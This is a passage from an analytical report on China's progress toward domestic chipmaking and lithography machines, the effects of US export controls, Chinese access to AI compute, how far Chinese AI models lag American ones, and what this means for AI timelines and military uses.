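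Too little use of its machines in real factories may slow China more than any missing part. A TSMC director described the ASML and TSMC engineers who developed EUV production as "one team". SMIC has far less experience than TSMC, and its advanced production already ruins more chips, which makes it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a fault. The controls on etching, deposition and inspection machines add to this problem, because a factory needs those machines to properly test a lithography machine at 5 nm.

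The Chinese government reportedly requires chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers. It is also trying to stop Chinese toolmakers from duplicating each other's work. In March 2026 senior figures from SMIC, Naura and other companies called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and urged the state to consolidate it. Aishengna, which has staff from two former rivals, seems to be one result.

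China's advantages help most with designing and building a first machine. The obstacles come later, when a company has to make many machines that run reliably for years. The industry needed nine years to get from the consortium of 1997 to ASML's first demonstration machines in 2006, then 14 more to reach 5 nm production. China covered the first stage in four years if its serious effort began in 2021, or in ten if it began in 2015. If it kept the same pace relative to ASML, it would reach 5 nm production in about 2031 with the 2021 start, or 2041 with the 2015 start.

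The 2031 date is probably too early, because the Shenzhen team had former ASML staff and salvaged parts, which will help less in mass production. China is more likely to beat the forecast for immersion DUV, because Chinese factories are already testing those machines and have years of experience using ASML's versions to make 7 nm chips. The early 2030s look plausible for DUV, but EUV before about 2035 would require AI or some new method to speed up the slow work of making the machine reliable.

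### Whether the controls hastened replacement

Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre, told Reuters that American controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". CSET thinks the controls almost certainly raised demand for Chinese machines. But China was trying to replace foreign machines long before the Netherlands blocked China's first EUV purchase in 2019, so some of the progress since then would have happened anyway.

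AMEC's growth is the best evidence for this. Its sales have grown by more than 35 percent a year on average since 2012, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), and its etching sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 35 percent higher than a year earlier. Sales growth appears to have followed one long trend, with no jump when the controls began. But growing at that rate makes a company 20 times larger in a decade, and few sustain it that long, so the controls may have helped AMEC avoid a slowdown.

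The industry as a whole did speed up. After almost two decades of state programmes, Chinese machines had only 8 percent of the domestic market in 2021. By 2025 their share had nearly tripled. The number of Chinese companies among the world's 20 largest toolmakers rose from one in 2022 to three in 2025. In machines that polish wafers flat, China's share of world sales rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, the first full year of the American controls.

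China's effort has changed most clearly in lithography. For years SMEE had government money but almost no customers. Then Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020, and SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna all appeared within the next three years. State plans alone had never produced so much activity. The timing suggests that export controls sped up the development of a Chinese lithography machine, though it is unclear by how much.

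The controls could have sped up China's replacement of foreign machines and still slowed its production of advanced chips. Three people told Reuters that the restrictions had held back China's chip industry for years and limited Huawei's output. Without them, Chinese factories could have bought EUV machines from ASML and might be making 5 nm chips in large numbers today. If so, the controls succeeded in denying China the technology, even if they also led it to develop its own machine sooner. Faster replacement matters to ASML, which could lose its Chinese market for good, and to any government that hopes to keep its leverage into the 2040s.

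The domestic purchasing rule makes it harder to separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy. The extra sales count as an effect of the controls only if Beijing adopted the rule because of them. The larger Big Fund and the recent boom in memory chips raise the same difficulty.

Technical difficulty seems to have mattered more than the controls in determining which machines China replaced first. China's largest gain between 2019 and 2024 was in machines that test simple chips, where its world share rose by 24 percentage points to 69 percent. The controls target advanced chip production, so they can't explain much of that gain. Over the same period, China gained no share in atomic layer deposition, which advanced factories need most.

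Purchase records from individual factories would be better evidence. Factories that make older chips can still buy most foreign machines. If they switched to Chinese suppliers as quickly as the restricted factories did, price or government pressure was probably the main reason. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because a factory that can still buy from ASML may choose a Chinese machine in case Washington later blocks the sales.

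Lifting a restriction would be another test, because some factories might return to foreign suppliers, as some Korean buyers of hydrogen fluoride did. Washington is more likely to add a restriction, by banning sales of immersion machines under the MATCH Act, which would also be a test. If Aishengna then delivered far more than the 20 machines it had already planned for 2027, the ban would be the most likely reason. If deliveries stayed near 20 because Japanese parts were still scarce, the ban would have created more demand than Aishengna could meet.

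## What control of chipmaking machines is worth in the AI race

China will probably lack its own machines for making advanced chips in volume until the early or mid-2030s. This shortage affects AI only indirectly, and its effect weakens at each step. Factories use the machines to make chips, companies put the chips in data centres, and the resulting compute, or capacity to train and run AI models, helps produce better models.

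### From machines to chips

Restricting chipmaking machines limits the quality of Chinese chips more than the quantity. According to the AI Futures Project, China's most advanced factories are still at 7 nm without EUV, while TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. Less advanced chips do less work for the same silicon and electricity, so a Chinese data centre needs more of them, and more power, to match an American one.

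The quantity of AI chips depends less on lithography because making them takes few machines. If an immersion machine can make 1.5 million exposures a year and each wafer needs 80, it can process almost 19,000 wafers a year. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, and if a third of them work, one machine produces about 375,000 usable chips a year. Ten machines would produce nearly four million.

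Published estimates of Chinese output are far below that. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026. Both figures are more than a year old, and Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective. But if they are even roughly right, something besides a lack of lithography machines must also be limiting output. Phone makers compete for the same factories, many chips come out faulty, and AI chips also need stacked memory that few companies can make.

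A ban on new immersion machines might therefore reduce China's output of AI chips only slightly at first, because Beijing could give those chips priority on the machines it already has. The supply of chips for phones and other civilian products would fall earlier.

### From chips to compute

According to Pham and Scholten's *The Chain of Peace* (2026), the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one. They note that the Federal Reserve called the data uncertain, but they doubt that measurement error could explain all of a gap that large. If the figures count computers by location, they leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

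China can get compute without making the chips itself. Washington bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but since January 2026 it has reviewed each application to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older, individually. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charges a 25 percent tariff on them. Ten Chinese companies have American approval to buy them. Each may buy up to about 100,000, but most of those chips must stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

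The tightest limit on China's supply of Nvidia's H200 chips now comes from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November 2026, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Huawei planned to make as many chips of its main model that year. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. China is giving up compute to secure customers for its own chipmakers, which makes sense only if it expects the race to last long enough for them to improve.

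Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. Export rules covered a chip's sale to China but not a Chinese company's use of one in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on licences for foreign data centres, is meant to close this gap. Data centres that already provide a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train other models.

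Other chips reach China illegally. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It is still unclear how many chips smugglers have diverted in total (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

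Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. It would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Pham and Scholten argue that controls gain time only if governments enforce them consistently, and that US reversals on the H200 and chip-design software have wasted some of that time.

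### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are about three or four months behind the best publicly available American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, Raschka found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

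On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337 on the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag would be 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model.

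Kimi briefly came even closer on a different Artificial Analysis index. In October it scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53 (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

Public tests may make the followers look closer than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap larger than any of these figures.

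Export controls don't fully explain why open-weight models lag, either. Amazon, which can buy any chip it likes, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, in December, but it was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi.

### What narrows the gap

A five-to-one disadvantage in compute has produced a surprisingly small lag in models. Rented and imported chips explain part of this, and more efficient methods explain some of the rest. Moonshot credits the large improvement in its earlier model, Kimi K3, to the model's design, which uses less compute to relate different parts of a text to each other and runs only some of the model's components at a time.

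American officials put more weight on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by Alibaba. A developer pays the American company once for a difficult answer and can then reuse it in training any number of times.

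A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This evidence is useful but far from decisive, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or got around them.

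The evidence fits the second view better. Distillation can transfer selected skills, but Reuters reports that it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced compute. In October, Kimi also scored above most of the models it would have been copying, which would be hard for a developer that only copied. Ideas move from China to the United States too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

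The dispute matters for policy. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better, and controls on chipmaking machines would matter less than account checks. If Chinese engineering is the main cause, limiting compute is one of the few options left. Leading companies may also gain a hard-to-copy advantage by training their models directly on user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that this will help closed models in some areas, but that the long-run gap will depend more on economics than on ability.

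### Turning a compute gap into months

A falling cost of AI limits how long a compute disadvantage can hold a country back. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can then afford the same result once the cost has fallen tenfold. The wait is

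months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

With a ratio of 10 and a 13-fold yearly fall, this gives about 11 months. The table shows how much the answer depends on the rate.

| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 13-fold | 80-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 to 1 | 18 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 25 months | 11 months | 6 months |

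Each of the three rates is plausible in some case. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost per question of scoring 75 percent fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. The threefold column represents a case in which the cost of training falls much more slowly than the cost of running a finished model.

Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of running models, but a laggard also has to train one. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so the two costs don't necessarily fall together. The calculation also assumes that the laggard gets every advance that lowers the cost, including better chips. China can read American papers and query American models, but it can't buy the newest chips. A benchmark score is also a fixed target. By the time the laggard reaches it, the leader has moved on, so a constant compute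 ratio produces a constant lag.

With a compute ratio of five to one and a 13-fold yearly fall, the formula predicts a lag of about eight months. That is longer than the three or four months on public tests and close to the lag on secret tests. The comparison is loose because no company trains a model with its country's entire compute. The competitors are individual companies, such as Moonshot and Anthropic, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

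The formula gives a rough estimate of how far machine controls would set back Chinese models. If the controls doubled the compute gap, Chinese models would fall about three months further behind at the 13-fold rate, and a second doubling would add another three months.

### AI timelines and lithography timelines

Whether a few months matter depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage. AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The group's dates for Chinese lithography are in the 2030s.

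| When the decisive period comes | China's own machines by then | Effect of controls on machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Immersion DUV in testing or early use; no working EUV | Older controls have already shaped the compute gap; new ones have had little time to work |
| Early to mid-2030s | Perhaps immersion DUV for 7 nm chips in volume; probably no EUV | Years of missing machines have added up, especially for the best chips |
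| 2040s | Probably both | Mostly gone, apart from whatever the leader gained in the meantime |

In a short race, the denial of EUV machines would easily last until the end. But a new ban on machine sales would come too late to change much, because the chips that count would already exist or be in production. At the factory in the earlier example, output over the first year of a ban would be only about 5 percent lower than planned. If all Chinese factories were like that one, and output would otherwise match the 600,000 chips Huawei had planned for 2026, China would lose about 30,000 chips in the first year of a ban that began at the start of 2027. Beijing could gain 20 times as many by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. For a race that ends in 2028, rules on selling, renting and smuggling chips therefore matter far more than new rules on machines. A ban on servicing would act faster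 than a ban on sales, but most machines would still keep running for the first year.

A short race would also make the existing lead more valuable. If costs fall 13-fold a year, three months of progress cuts them roughly in half. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do today, and costs would fall about 600-fold. The leader could also run five times as many AI researchers as a rival with a fifth of its compute. It might also stop releasing its best models, so the rival could not distil them. The small gap on today's tests could then widen quickly.

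This happens only if AI can improve AI mainly by thinking and running software. If progress still depends on slow experiments, or on building new factories and power stations, the leader's three-month lead would still be worth about three months.

The two timelines also affect each other. If AI speeds up work on lithography machines, China could have EUV before the late 2030s, even if it gets the best AI several months after the United States. A deliberate slowdown in AI would make the controls less valuable, because Chinese toolmakers would have more years to catch up before the decisive period.

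### A race with no finish line

Some people doubt that there will be a decisive period. They think AI is more like electricity than the first atomic bomb, and that countries will keep improving it and finding uses for it for decades. A country that was always four months behind would get each benefit four months late, and how it used AI in its factories, hospitals and offices could easily matter more than the lag.

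China seems to be preparing partly for that kind of contest. Pham and Scholten say that its current five-year plan puts expanding domestic capacity first, even if the hardware is less advanced. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing. A small model that runs on a 7 nm chip may be good enough for such uses.

Compute would still matter in a race without an end, because companies need it every time someone uses a model. A compute shortage would mean higher prices, slower services and fewer users in China, however good its best model was. But the drawbacks of limiting machine sales, which are lost sales and faster replacement of the supplier's machines, would also continue indefinitely. Machine controls are therefore worth most if the decisive period comes after they have had several years to work but before China has its own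 EUV machines, roughly in the early to mid-2030s.

### Military uses

The US government justifies its chip rules mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security says advanced AI could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, use cyberattacks to spy and cause disruption, and spread disinformation. Pham and Scholten add autonomous weapons, command and control, and mass surveillance. These uses need very different amounts of compute.

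| Use | What it probably needs |
|---|---|
| Guiding a missile or recognising a drone's targets | A small, specialised model on an older chip inside the weapon |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | A strong model, but not always the newest |
| Watching millions of cameras or running thousands of AI agents | A lot of compute, though older chips can provide it |
| Designing new weapons with the best available AI | A frontier model, and therefore frontier compute to train it |

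Only the cyber row has direct evidence here. The Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Anyone can download the model, so controls on chipmaking machines don't keep it from China's armed forces.

Even when the Chinese military needs a lot of compute, it can get priority over civilian users, as the Soviet armed forces did. China has 15 percent of the world's compute, which is much more than the Soviet Union ever had relative to the West. Export controls would hurt the Chinese military most if it needed a model that no Chinese company could train, or if war used up chips and drones faster than factories could replace them.

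Pham and Scholten think dependence on foreign machines also has military value because it discourages China from invading Taiwan. TSMC's factories can't run for long without Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American software, so an army that captured them would gain little. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Controls that push China to build its own supply chain weaken this deterrent, so Pham and Scholten want narrower controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

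They admit that they assume the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who thought the next few years were the most dangerous might reasonably prefer the technological lead. Their deterrent also addresses only one motive for war, since Beijing wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed. If war did come, the United States would lose compute as well, because TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips.
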